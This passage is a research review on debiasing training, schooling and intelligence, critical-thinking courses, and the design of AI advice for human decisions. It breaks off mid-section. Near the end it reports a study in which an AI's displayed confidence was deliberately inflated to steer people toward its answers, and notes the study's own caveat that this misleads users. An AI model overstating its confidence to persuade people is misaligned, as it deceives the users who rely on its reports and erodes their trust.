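In *Thinking Critically About Critical Thinking*, Watson uses the course's own rule about opportunity costs to question the course. He is unsure whether students who do well on such a test think critically in real life, and he doubts that a whole course is worth the time, especially for younger students, who need factual knowledge to think with. The researchers also call the course expensive. They don't know how much of it is necessary, because the study cannot separate the effects of the public commitment, the rhymes, the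 mixed practice and the grades.

### Training people who assess national risks

Both of these studies involved students. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, tested people whose job is to judge uncertain events. Many governments ask experts every few years to estimate the likelihood and potential damage of floods, pandemics, terrorist attacks and similar events. The researchers ran their experiment in 2022 at the closing conference of one such exercise, in a European country they had agreed not to name. The 71 analysts who took part had an average of 19 years' work experience. The researchers also tested 118 master's students on risk-related courses for comparison.

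In a training session of about 40 minutes, participants heard a 15-minute lecture on cognitive biases and then worked together on the racing case that Sellier and colleagues had used as a test. Before and after the training, they answered questions on confirmation bias, such as which evidence they would look for to test a claim. Half of the questions were about national risks and half were about other subjects.

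Both groups gave fewer biased answers after the training, and the analysts improved about as much as the students. The analysts were also less biased than the students before the training, even on subjects outside their work, which the researchers had not expected. As with the senior physicians, experience may not be the reason. After the training, the analysts still chose the biased answer more than 35% of the time, on both risk questions and other questions.

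The improvement is hard to attribute to the training because there was no untrained group. Calculated from the published statistics, it was roughly 0.35 of the standard deviation of people's changes. In the Boston experiment by Yoon and colleagues, the untrained group improved by 0.38 on the same kind of measure just by taking a similar test twice. The comparison is loose, because the Boston test covered other biases and Heerma van Voss and colleagues gave people different questions the second time. Still, practice alone might account for the whole gain.

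The second test came straight after the case, so the study did not measure how long the gain lasts. It also did not measure the accuracy of the analysts' forecasts, the outcome a government would care about most. The analysts had already finished the national assessment before the training. Heerma van Voss and colleagues recommend such training as a low-cost way to improve national risk analysis, but they rely on the Paris study for evidence that gains on questionnaires carry over to real judgements.

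Of the 71 analysts, 56 completed both questionnaires, mostly because work commitments kept the others from attending every session. Those 56 were still more than half of the country's analysts at this level, so a researcher could hardly recruit many more. Such small populations are one reason studies of professionals tend to be small.

### Forecasting tournaments

The best evidence that training can improve judgements about real events comes from forecasting tournaments that the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity ran between 2011 and 2015. Five university teams competed to forecast political and economic outcomes, such as who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, collected more than a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers on about 500 questions.

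Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting tournaments*, credit the win to training, incentives for careful thinking in teams and prediction markets, groups of the best forecasters, and algorithms that combined everyone's forecasts. The win alone therefore doesn't show that training helped. But the researchers randomly assigned some forecasters to training and others to none, and Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, compared the two groups.

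The training took less than an hour a year and covered common biases and political knowledge. Collins's *Better forecasting* describes two versions. One taught probabilistic reasoning, such as starting from how often similar events have happened. The other taught people to build scenarios by questioning assumptions, considering best and worst cases, and checking that the probabilities of all the options added up to 100%.

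The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score. It takes the difference between each probability a forecaster gave and what happened (1 for the option that came true, 0 for the others), squares the differences and adds them up. Someone who gives an event a 70% chance, and the event happens, scores

(1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.3)² = 0.18

Lower scores are better. A 50% forecast on a yes-or-no question always scores 0.50, and a confident mistake scores much worse, about 1.8 for a 95% forecast of something that does not happen.

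Trained forecasters had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than untrained ones in each of the four years. For the event above, that is like moving a forecast from 70% to about 71% or 72%. Because squaring the errors makes confident mistakes count heavily, a forecaster could also gain 10% mainly by avoiding a few of them. Either way, the benefit is modest, and the lesson was very short. Collins calls it a rare exception, because there is otherwise limited evidence that training people directly against their biases improves their decisions.

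The experiment was, in effect, repeated in each of the four years, although the same team ran it every time and gave the training again each year. The results show that an hour's lesson helped over a season of forecasts. They don't show how much of the benefit would remain without the yearly lesson, or which part of the lesson helped, and Chang and colleagues leave the second question to future work.

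### How the four studies compare

| | Who was trained | Task | Time since training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sellier and colleagues | Students who picked an earlier session | Unannounced case in a class | 18 days on average | 58.8% chose to race, against 72.2% |
| Bishop and colleagues | Students who picked the course | Ratings of short arguments | 16 months | Gaps of 1.1 to 2.6 points on a scale of 1 to 7, on four biases out of five |
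| Heerma van Voss and colleagues | Everyone | Questionnaire at a conference or in class | Same session | Fewer biased answers, accuracy unmeasured |
| Chang and colleagues | Forecasters chosen at random | Forecasts of real events | Up to a tournament season | Brier scores 6% to 11% better |

Of the four studies, only the forecasting study combines random assignment with an outcome that the researchers could not influence, such as an election result. It found one of the smaller effects, while the largest were in the study whose test most resembled its lessons. Anyone planning a course should therefore expect a gain closer to the forecasters' than to the philosophy students'.

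On durability, the position is almost reversed. Only Bishop and colleagues waited more than a year, and they found encouraging evidence that a simple rule can stay with people that long, though they had just 28 volunteers. The Paris study suggests that the effect of one session may weaken within days or weeks, but its numbers are too small to be sure. Repeated practice over months is the most plausible reason for the difference. But the two studies also set different tasks, and a student can recognise a sunk cost more easily in a short paragraph than in two graphs with different scales.

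None of the four studies recorded the decisions people made in their jobs. The forecasters made the kind of judgement closest to those made at work, but they were volunteers in a contest, and no policy depended on their answers.

They also had a cue that most workers lack. Being asked for the probability that an event would happen by a certain date reminded them to use what they had learned about probability. The tournament is therefore a fair model for jobs in which people routinely write down probabilities, such as intelligence analysis or insurance, but a poorer one for the work of a doctor on a busy ward. The students in Paris had no such cue, and most of those who had played the game still chose to race.

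Employers can supply a cue themselves. A hospital's order form for a biopsy could include a field for the patient's chance of cancer, much as the tournament had its forecasters give probabilities. The form would prompt doctors to use their training to estimate that chance. The Good Judgment Project also joined the two remedies by training its forecasters and then having an algorithm combine their answers, with whatever errors remained. Tetlock and colleagues list both the training and the algorithm among the reasons for the project's success.

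## What schooling and general mental practice do for reasoning

An hour's lesson, or even a semester of one subject, mostly improves the kind of judgement it teaches. School lasts ten years or more and covers many subjects, so it might strengthen reasoning in general. People who stay in school longer score higher on intelligence tests. But children with high scores also tend to stay longer, so comparing graduates with people who left at 15 doesn't show how much the schooling added. Researchers can hardly assign children at random to an extra year of school, so they look for natural experiments, in which a law or a date of birth gives some people more schooling than others for reasons unrelated to their ability.

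### Reforms and birthdays

Between 1955 and 1972, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, and districts made the change at different times. Men took an intelligence test at about 19 when they entered military service, so researchers could compare men from districts that had made the change with men from districts that had not. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (Ritchie, Bates and Deary, 2015) reports an estimated gain of 3.7 IQ points for each extra year of schooling, on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

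The calculation has to allow for pupils who would have stayed on anyway. Suppose a reform lengthens schooling by 0.3 years on average, and scores rise by 0.6 points more than in districts without the reform. The effect of a full extra year is then

0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2 IQ points

This assumes that the reform affected scores only by keeping pupils in school. If the same districts hired better teachers at the same time, the estimate would be too high.

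Other studies use the cut-off birth date that decides when a child starts school. Two children born a day apart on either side of the cut-off are almost the same age, but one has had a year more of school. Researchers measure how scores rise with age within each grade, extend that trend past the cut-off, and treat any remaining jump as the effect of schooling. In a study of more than 12,000 Israeli children, a year of school raised test scores about twice as much as a year of age.

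In a third method, which needs no natural experiment, researchers test people in childhood and again as adults, then compare those with similar first scores but different amounts of education. *How much does education improve intelligence* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 142 results from all three kinds of study, with about 616,000 participants. The last column shows its estimates after correcting for publication bias.

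| Method | Participants | Average age at the test | IQ points per extra year | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting for an earlier test | 51,645 | 63 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Change in compulsory schooling | 456,963 | 48 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| School-entry cut-off | 107,204 | 10 | 5.2 | 4.2 |

A gain of 2.1 points would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. The cut-off studies give the largest estimates, but they tested children who were still at school, often on reading, arithmetic and other taught subjects. The gain was 6.2 points on tests of taught subjects and 3.8 on other tests. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no cut-off study that followed the children into adulthood.

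The reform studies are the best evidence that the benefit lasts. Their estimates were 1.7 points for people tested at 18 and 2.4 for people tested at 71, a difference that chance could explain. In the studies that adjusted for an earlier test score, the estimate fell from 2.2 points at 18 to 0.5 at 83.

### Why the estimate for university is weaker

University isn't compulsory, so no reform makes a whole population attend, and researchers have to estimate its effect by adjusting for scores on an earlier test. Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues (2024), in *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, argue that this method overestimates the effect of university. Suppose two ten-year-olds both score 110, one on a lucky day and the other on an unlucky one. The unlucky child is the more able of the two and is more likely to go to university. When that child scores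 higher as an adult, the usual analysis attributes the whole difference to the degree.

Eriksson and colleagues reanalysed data on 6,766 people born in Britain in 1970, who had taken an intelligence test at 10 and a numeracy test at 34. The usual method gave a gain of about 0.9 IQ points per year of higher education. After correcting for the imperfect childhood test and the coarse scoring of the adult test, they estimated 0.4 points, with a 95% interval from 0.27 to 0.57. At that rate, a four-year degree adds less than two points. The true figure may be lower, because the analysis didn't adjust for parents' education or occupation. Much of the gain seemed to come in the first two years.

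*Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* uses gene variants associated with longer schooling as a kind of natural experiment, and estimates that each extra year of schooling raises intelligence by 0.16 standard deviations, or about 2.4 IQ points. It also finds that intelligence affects schooling to a similar degree, which makes simple comparisons between people with more and less schooling misleading.

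### General ability or specific skills

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a single statistical factor called g, or general intelligence. Schooling could raise test scores by raising g, which would help with almost any mental task, or by improving separate skills, so higher scores alone are not enough to tell which has happened.

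Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found gains on every broad type of test they examined. In the reform studies, scores on tests of reasoning, memory and speed rose by 2.3 points per year of schooling, so pupils had gained more than facts. *Education Is Positively and Causally Linked With Spatial Navigation Ability* used reforms of the school-leaving age to link schooling to how well people find their way in a video game, a skill schools hardly teach. But most studies in the meta-analysis looked at individual tests and did not estimate general intelligence (g), so Ritchie and Tucker-Drob left open whether schooling raises it.

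Ritchie, Bates and Deary tested whether education raises general ability (g) or particular skills, using 1,091 people who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and took ten varied tests at 70. Direct effects on particular skills fitted the data better than an effect on all the tests through g. The study did not draw on a school reform, so it has the same selection problem as the university studies, but it suggests that scores can rise broadly without a rise in general ability. Schools may, for example, teach children to concentrate and to think in abstract terms, which would help on many tests.

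Neither answer settles whether schooling reduces bias. People taking an intelligence test are given instructions and the facts they need, whereas someone who overlooks a base rate usually doesn't notice that there is anything to calculate. Nearly all the physicians in Eddy's survey misjudged the probability of cancer after a positive mammogram, despite having more schooling than almost anyone.

### Teaching critical thinking in schools and colleges

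Critical thinking courses aim at judgement more directly. According to Clearing House Unterricht (2023), a research service for teachers at the Technical University of Munich, the largest meta-analysis of these courses, by Philip Abrami and colleagues in 2015, found an average effect of g = 0.30 for participants ranging from schoolchildren to adults. An effect of that size would put about 62% of taught students above the average untaught one, and is close to the 0.26 that Swaryandini and colleagues found for debiasing training. Teaching seemed to help most when students discussed questions with each other and their teacher, worked on realistic problems and had a mentor.

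The average effect is larger in studies with weaker designs. Clearing House Unterricht's *Critical Thinking as an Instructional Goal* (2023) reports an average of 0.39 for 363 results from studies without a control group, 0.33 for 361 from studies that compared existing groups, and 0.30 for 128 from randomized experiments. Measuring a class before and after a course, without a control group, therefore seems to overstate the course's benefit by about a third.

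*Does College Teach Critical Thinking* (Huber and Kuncel, 2016) combined 71 reports from 48 years of research. The American Educational Research Association's *Study Snapshot* (2015) summarizes the gain in critical thinking as moving a student from the 50th percentile to the 72nd over four years. If scores are normally distributed, that is about 0.58 of a standard deviation, or 0.15 a year. Gains became smaller over the decades. This may be because colleges got worse at teaching, because students arrived with better skills, or because students arrived less prepared as more people enrolled.

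Slate Star Codex's *College And Critical Thinking* (2015), a blogger's survey of older studies, discusses how hard it is to separate the effects of college on reasoning from those of growing up. Conversable Economist's *Higher Education and Critical Thinking* (2022) reports that on a later international test, 58% of students entering higher education scored in the two lowest bands, as did 47% of those about to leave.

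Huber and Kuncel also found that extra instruction in general critical thinking produced no larger gains in the long run. Nursing programmes require such instruction, but nursing students improved no more than others. The apparent conflict with Abrami's 0.30 probably arises because courses give students an early advantage on the skills they cover, which fades or disappears as other students catch up over the following years. Huber also pointed out that the time could go to reading, writing or mathematics. The critical thinking class at Florida State University had much larger effects, but it taught a few exact rules and tested students on those.

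A newer review casts doubt on the data behind all such averages. Schoute and Alexander (2025) planned to combine the results of 45 studies of critical thinking teaching in higher education, published between 2010 and 2023, but too many reports lacked the necessary statistics. The tests often didn't match the studies' own definitions of critical thinking, and many reports gave too little detail to support a claim that the teaching had caused the gains. An effect of 0.30 may therefore average over courses with quite different aims.

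### Statistics courses and everyday problems

The best case for teaching general rules came from psychologists at the University of Michigan in the 1980s. In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) taught the law of large numbers, which holds that a larger random sample is more likely to resemble the population it comes from. In one of their test problems, a student choosing between two colleges has to weigh a personal impression against friends' experiences there. A good answer gives more weight to the friends' experiences because they are the larger sample.

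Their first experiment divided 347 adults and high-school students into five groups. One group read about sampling and watched the experimenter draw coloured gumballs from an urn. Another read three worked examples about measurable matters, such as sport. A third did both, which took about 25 minutes. The other two groups had no lesson, though one of them read a one-sentence definition of the rule. The untaught groups used statistical ideas in 42% and 44% of their answers, the groups with one kind of lesson in 54% and 56%, and the group with both in 64%. Of these statistical answers, 71% were good ones in the group with both lessons, compared with 54% in the untaught groups.

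People trained only on examples about measurable things improved just as much on questions about personal impressions. That is more transfer than Boissin and colleagues obtained between base rates and conjunctions. But all the test problems here involved the same rule, and the instructions told trained participants that the rule might be helpful. The hint alone can't explain the result, since reading the definition had almost no effect. Fong and colleagues also deliberately avoided problems that hardly any untrained person solves, and many of the best-known biases appear on such problems.

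Their last experiment removed the hint. They chose 193 men at random from an introductory statistics course and telephoned half in the first week of the semester and half in the last. The caller said it was a survey of students' opinions on sport, and none of the men voiced suspicion. One question was why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse the next season. A statistical answer is that an exceptional season is partly luck, so the next tends to be closer to the player's average (regression to the mean). The share of men who gave a statistical answer rose from 16% in the first week to 37% in the last. On a question about early-season batting averages, it rose from 50% to 70%. Answers to two other questions did not improve, and the researchers could not explain why.

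This finding is one of the few answers to Kahneman's remark that the world doesn't provide cues, because nothing in the call pointed to the statistics class. But nobody telephoned students who weren't taking statistics, so a semester of other courses, or of following baseball, could account for some of the rise. Even after a full course, most of the men still gave a non-statistical answer to the rookie question.

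Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett (1988), in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, asked whether the subject a person studies affects how well they reason. They tested graduate students at the start of their first year and again at the start of their third. Some questions covered statistics and research methods, such as whether more sightings of bald eagles mean more eagles or just more birdwatchers. Others covered if-then rules. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, four cards show A, B, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. To check the rule, one has to turn over the A and the 7, but most people don't choose the 7.

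The table gives the gains as a share of the standard deviation of students' changes, calculated from the published statistics.

| Field | Students tested twice | Statistics and methods | If-then rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 24 | 1.10 | 0.47 |
| Medicine | 87 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Law | 77 | 0.13, not significant | 0.33 |
| Chemistry | 18 | No significant gain | No significant gain |

The pattern fits what each field teaches. Psychologists and doctors deal with uncertain causes and biased samples, and lawyers deal with permissions and obligations, which have an if-then form. Laboratory chemists need to reason about these things less often. Taking the test twice is unlikely to explain the gains, because a separate group of 129 medical students did no better when they retook it after six weeks. Psychology students at the University of California, Los Angeles, improved less, which the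 researchers attributed to more of them specialising in areas such as physiology.

The same research group found that some general rules are hard to teach. A full course in formal logic did not help people with the card puzzle, but a short lesson on how obligations work did. When told that every purchase over $20 needs a signature, people easily see which receipts to check, although the logic is the same as in the card puzzle. Lehman and colleagues conclude that teaching works when it sharpens a rule people already use in daily life. If so, a doctor may gain more from a lesson on sampling than from one on symbolic logic.

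### Mental exercise without a rule

Teachers long justified Latin and geometry as exercise for the mind. The psychologist Edward Thorndike tested that idea in the early twentieth century and found little transfer even between similar tasks. People who had practised estimating the areas of rectangles of one size and shape improved little on rectangles of another. Later psychologists found that solving a puzzle such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves discs between pegs, did not help people solve another with the same structure but a different story.

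Brain-training games are based on the same hope, that practice on memory and attention tasks will strengthen thinking in general. In a 2010 trial led by Adrian Owen, 11,430 people practised such tasks online several times a week for six weeks. They got better at every task they practised but showed no gain on untrained tests, even closely related ones. A longer programme might do more. Fong and colleagues' participants, by contrast, improved on new subjects after 25 minutes of training because they had learned a rule that also applied to those subjects.

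Even gains from well-designed programmes tend to fade. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob note that the effects of targeted help such as pre-school have usually shrunk by early adulthood, while the effects of extra years at school last. They suggest that longer schooling leads people into more demanding jobs, which give them continued mental practice.

### What records over decades can show

The longest follow-up in the trials of training was 16 months, whereas some people in the studies of school reforms took their tests more than fifty years after leaving school. A law also reaches pupils who would never sign up for a course, and people taking a military entrance test don't think of it as a test of their schooling.

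But a reform that adds a year of school changes pupils' lessons, classmates and later jobs all at once, so the studies can't show whether the benefit came from mathematics, essays or something else. Reforms also affect only the pupils who would otherwise have left as early as possible. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* cautions that further study may do less for people who already have a lot of education, perhaps because they would otherwise be doing demanding work. The effect of an extra school year on 15-year-olds in the 1960s is therefore a poor guide to what another course would do for a hospital doctor. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no study that had tested whether the added IQ points themselves improve people's work or health.

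Selection is the larger problem for research on higher education, because students can drop out. At Michigan, the chemistry students who dropped out had averaged 1,676 on the graduate entrance examination, while those who stayed had averaged 1,880. Anyone who compared all the first-year students with those still enrolled two years later would have mistaken the loss of weaker students for an effect of teaching. Lehman and colleagues avoided this by testing the same people twice, but they could not rule out that students who choose psychology were already more ready to learn statistics.

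Employers could avoid both problems by copying Norway's staggered timetable. A hospital group that plans to train all its doctors could draw lots to decide which hospitals start this year and which start next year, then compare the two groups' diagnoses before the second group starts.

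## Experiments that change the advice and leave the person as is

A hospital that trains its doctors waits months to see results, but it can change overnight what an AI adviser shows them. Researchers can test a new design on hundreds of people online within days. Their experiments vary what the adviser recommends, when it gives advice, how confident it appears and which choices it leaves open.

### The gap between advised people and the AI alone

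Someone who always copied an AI's recommendation would do as well as the AI, and someone who also corrected a few of its mistakes would do better. But people who get an AI's advice seldom do better than the AI. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, cite a 2021 review by Patrick Hemmer and colleagues, who found 53 articles that measured people alone, an algorithm alone, and people with the algorithm's advice. The advised people did best in only 16 of them.

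In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone analyzed 370 results from 106 experiments and found that people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the combination beat both where people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46) but fell short of the AI where the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54). The losses came from decisions, while tasks such as writing showed gains. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect.

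The loss reappears in newer research. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find papers, read them and extract the numbers. They combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). If scores are normally distributed, the average combination scored at about the 36th percentile of the better party working alone.

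The second figure is less certain because only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone. Without eight outliers, the loss shrinks to 0.20. The gain over people alone may be overestimated, since smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can be a sign of publication bias. Vaccaro and colleagues also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the agents' work. Still, two analyses of almost entirely different studies found effects in the same direction.

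Combinations of people and AI did better in experiments that gave each a different part of the task. This is only a correlation across experiments, but it suggests looking at how designers divide the work. Many AI advisers recommend whatever the algorithm would do by itself, even when the person would have been right without advice.

### Advice aimed at the hard cases

McLaughlin and Spiess ask which recommendations would change people's decisions for the better. They adapt a method that statisticians use for trials in which some patients don't take the drug that the doctor prescribes. In their model, an algorithm can recommend yes, recommend no, or make no recommendation. A person who ignores it makes the same decision every time. A person who complies adopts any recommendation and decides alone when there is none. The model excludes two odd reactions: doing the opposite of the advice, and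 changing one's mind merely because a recommendation exists, whatever it is. The outcome is then

final decision = the recommendation, if there is one and the person complies

final decision = the person's own choice, in every other case

A recommendation matters only when it changes a decision. An algorithm adds nothing by being right about cases the person already gets right, so training it to be right as often as possible overall may improve it on cases where people don't need help.

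McLaughlin and Spiess tested this online with 1,083 people. Participants decided whether to hire each of 25 imaginary applicants, some good and some bad, and could win a $2 bonus if one randomly chosen decision was right. They knew the role each applicant wanted, while the algorithm's only input was the applicant's personality type, from A to E. Either fact alone was enough to get 76% of decisions right. Participants could look at a chart of the whole pool throughout. The published percentages imply the following pool, with five applicants of each type.

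| Type | 2 engineers | 2 in sales | 1 in communications | Algorithm's best guess | Advice for the hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Good | Bad | Bad | Don't hire | Don't hire |
| B | Good | Good | Bad | Hire | Hire |
| C | Good | Good | Bad | Hire | Hire |
| D | Good | Good | Good | Hire | Hire |
| E | Good | Bad | Good | Hire | Don't hire |

The two sets of advice differ only for type E. Three of the five applicants of that type are good, so an algorithm deciding alone should hire. But two of the good ones are engineers, and participants know that engineers are always good. They are unsure only about the other three, two of whom are bad, so "don't hire" is the more useful advice.

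An algorithm that decided alone by the hard-case rule would get 18 of the 25 applicants right, one fewer than the best-guess algorithm, but people made better decisions with its advice. They were right 69.5% of the time without advice, 76.2% with the algorithm's best guess, and 81.6% with the hard-case advice. The hard-case advice achieved complementarity, since neither the participants nor the best possible algorithm exceeded 76% alone. Participants who got the best guess overrode it on about a fifth of decisions, but their good and bad overrides cancelled out, so they did no better than if they had copied it.

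Two further versions made no recommendation for types B and C, where the role alone gives the right answer. With this change, the best-guess version scored 78.8% and the hard-case version 80.1%. In theory, this hard-case version was the best of all, because a perfectly logical participant would have made only one mistake in 25 with it. Participants did no better with it than with the simpler advice, so the added complexity may have cancelled out the benefit.

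The result depended on people understanding the advice. About 35% of those who started the survey failed a test on the rules of the game and never reached the decisions. Of the 961 participants who received advice, 376 answered at least one question about their own algorithm incorrectly, and they got no extra benefit from the three redesigned versions. The gains came from the 585 who understood their algorithm. Explaining how an adviser works is a small amount of AI literacy training, so even this experiment, which adapted the advice to people, relied partly on training them.

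A real employer would also lack the chart. It would see how well people worked only if it hired them, and it would not know in advance how managers would react to advice. McLaughlin and Spiess work out the safest advice for a designer who knows only how people decide without help and which of those decisions were mistakes. Their rule is to recommend the opposite choice wherever people's usual choice is wrong often enough. Unaided participants rejected some type D applicants, all of whom were good, so "hire" can only help there. For type E, the rule's recommendation depends on how much more likely people are to follow advice when they would otherwise be wrong. If they are much more likely, the rule gives the advice that scored 81.6%. If they are only somewhat more likely, it gives the advice that scored 76.2%. The designer can't determine which case applies from records of unaided decisions.

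Trying several versions and keeping the best recommendation for each type did not solve the problem either. On the study's own data, this method selected the version that had scored 78.8%. A likely reason is that people's reaction to one recommendation depends on the others they receive.

### Advice only when it is likely to help

An adviser that knows the person's first answer can use it to decide whether to give advice, instead of only guessing which cases are hard. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, had 1,096 people on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk estimate the risk that criminal defendants would commit another crime or miss their court date if released before trial. Each person judged 50 real cases on a scale from 0% to 100%. One algorithm estimated the same risk, and a second algorithm compared the two estimates and decided whether to show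 the person the first algorithm's estimate. The second algorithm had learned to do this from 6,250 predictions by earlier participants, and it made the right choice about 74% of the time. Unlike the designer in the teaching model, it considered each decision separately and never accepted a worse prediction now to get a better one later.

The researchers scored each prediction as 1 − (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 otherwise. This works like the forecasters' Brier score, except that higher is better. The risk algorithm alone scored about 0.80.

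| | No advice | Advice every time | Advice when likely to help | Advice only when truly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.719 | 0.770 | 0.781 | 0.825 |
| Rated low risk, but broke the terms | 36.3% | 41.8% | 51.4% | 37.5% |
| Rated high risk, but kept the terms | 52.6% | 38.0% | 22.9% | 19.6% |

The last column is a benchmark that would require the adviser to know how each case turned out. Another group received advice at random moments and scored 0.755, worse than people who always received it, so the benefit came from the timing of the advice, not from giving it less often.

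Selective advice made people miss more high-risk defendants. Noti and Chen report that 32.6% of their defendants were high-risk. At that rate, among 1,000 defendants, people who always received advice would miss about 136 high-risk defendants and wrongly flag about 256 others. People who received selective advice would miss about 168 and wrongly flag about 154. They would make about 70 fewer mistakes in total, but about 30 more defendants would break their terms after a low-risk rating. Whether a court should prefer selective advice depends on how it weighs a new crime against a needless detention.

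The accuracy gain is also less impressive than it looks. Answering 30% for every defendant would have scored about 0.78, the same as people with selective advice. Noti and Chen also report a simpler score, 1 minus the size of the error, on which people with selective advice scored 0.622 and the algorithm about 0.60. But answering 0% every time would have scored 0.67, so this measure mostly rewards low estimates.

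People followed selective advice more closely. When the advice differed from their own estimate, they switched to exactly the advised figure 73.5% of the time, compared with 30.5% among people who always saw advice. Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect. In the group with random timing, people who saw advice less often moved further towards it when it came. But in the selective group, seeing advice also hinted that the first estimate was off, and the experiment can't separate these two explanations.

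Advice also increased the racial disparity in people's errors. On a measure of how much more harshly errors fell on Black defendants than on white ones, people scored 0.094 without advice, 0.152 with constant advice and 0.145 with selective advice. The risk algorithm had the largest disparity, although it was not given defendants' race. The data covered only defendants whom judges had released, so the algorithm had no data on how the others would have behaved.

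### Why an honest confidence score can mislead

Many advisers display a probability and leave people to decide how much to trust it. These probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the predicted outcome occurs, so that, for example, 60% of the patients given a 60% probability of illness are ill. Even calibrated probabilities can lead a sensible doctor to the wrong decisions.

Suppose software gives each of 200 patients a 60% chance of a bacterial infection, and 120 of them have one. Of the 200, 100 look ill to the doctor, mostly because of a fever the software has already taken into account. The other 100 look well but have a worrying blood result that the doctor underrates. The infection is present in 45 of those who look ill and 75 of those who look well. A doctor who treats patients only when both the software and their own impression suggest illness will treat the 100 who look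 ill and make the right decision for 70 of the 200 patients. Treating everybody would be right for 120. The best rule is to treat only the patients who look well, which is right for 130, but a doctor is unlikely to think of it.

*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proves that there are infinitely many situations in which a doctor cannot make the best decisions by becoming more willing to treat as her own confidence or the software's rises. These situations can arise even if the software's score is perfectly calibrated and the doctor's own confidence is a good guide across all patients. The problem occurs when the true probability of the outcome falls as the doctor and the software both become more confident in it.

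They propose recording the doctor's impression first and calibrating the score separately for each level of the doctor's confidence. In the example, the software would show 45% for patients who look ill to the doctor and 75% for those who look well. If the doctor then treats everyone with a score above 50%, the decision is right for 130 patients and requires no unusual insight.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested the idea in a card game with 703 people. In each of 24 rounds, the player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random. The player then saw an AI's calibrated probability of red and could change the guess. For one group, the researchers chose the 21 cards to create the mismatch. Players in this group tended to see too few red cards when the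 pile's share of red was higher than the AI's probability, and too many when it was lower. Of two other groups, one saw a fair sample and the other saw a sample skewed the opposite way.

Players whose first guess was wrong switched to the better colour at least 15 percentage points more often in those two groups than in the mismatched one. All three groups saw the same AI figures and only the cards differed, so this comparison shows that mismatch is harmful, but not that a designer can remove it by adjusting the advice.

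A fourth group saw the same misleading cards, but with AI figures that the researchers had recalibrated to players' confidence, using data from a further 302 people. The gain was 0.02 whether players' first guess was right or wrong, though the evidence for it was weak among those who had guessed wrong. Recalibration had cut the largest mismatch from 0.20 to 0.12, compared with 0.06 among players with a fair sample. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a bigger gain from finer recalibration but have not tested it. There is little reason yet to expect much from this method in a hospital, where doctors express their confidence less neatly than players in a card game.

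### Overstated confidence and second-best advice

A designer could also correct for people's reluctance to change their estimates by exaggerating the AI's advice. If the true chance is 48%, and a doctor starts at 75% and averages every figure with their own, showing them a false figure of 21% will bring them to 48%.

In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tried a milder version. Participants answered questions such as which period a painting came from, which city a photograph showed, or whether a comment was sarcastic. They moved a pointer along a scale to show their answer and how sure they were, saw the advice as a mark on the scale, and could then move the pointer again. About half the time they left it where it was. The researchers trained a model to predict when people would move the pointer and how far, and used it to choose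 how much to inflate the advice's displayed confidence, without changing which answer it favoured.

The inflated advice led to higher final accuracy than the honest version. Among participants in Britain, the gain was 8.5 points on the paintings and 1.7 on the cities, though each task had only 50 people, divided between the two versions. The advice was also right about 90% of the time on paintings, where people alone managed 64%, so almost anything that made them follow it would have helped. Inflation also makes wrong advice more persuasive, and the gains were smaller on tasks where the advice was right 78% of the time.

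Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that the method can mislead users, and say it isn't suitable for practical use. Their participants never learned whether an answer was right, so they couldn't discover that the adviser was overstating its confidence. A doctor who used the system for a year might notice, and then discount its warnings even when they weren't overstated.

Avshalom Elmalech and colleagues argued in 2015 that when the best choice seems strange to people, an adviser can improve their decisions more by deliberately recommending a second-best option closer to what they find natural. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's model reaches a similar conclusion for people who follow advice only some of the time. The hard-case advice in the hiring experiment was also second-best, because it would have done worse alone. But every participant saw the full rule for each recommendation on the screen,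 and the advice worked best for people who understood it, whereas an inflated confidence score probably stops working once people know about it.

### Displays that persuade

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether showing people more of an AI's reasoning helps them judge it. In the experiment, 240 people with some experience of buying used cars judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable. The AI's recommendation was right for 75% of the cars. Some participants saw only the recommendation. Others also saw a written explanation, the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and the technical details, or all of these.

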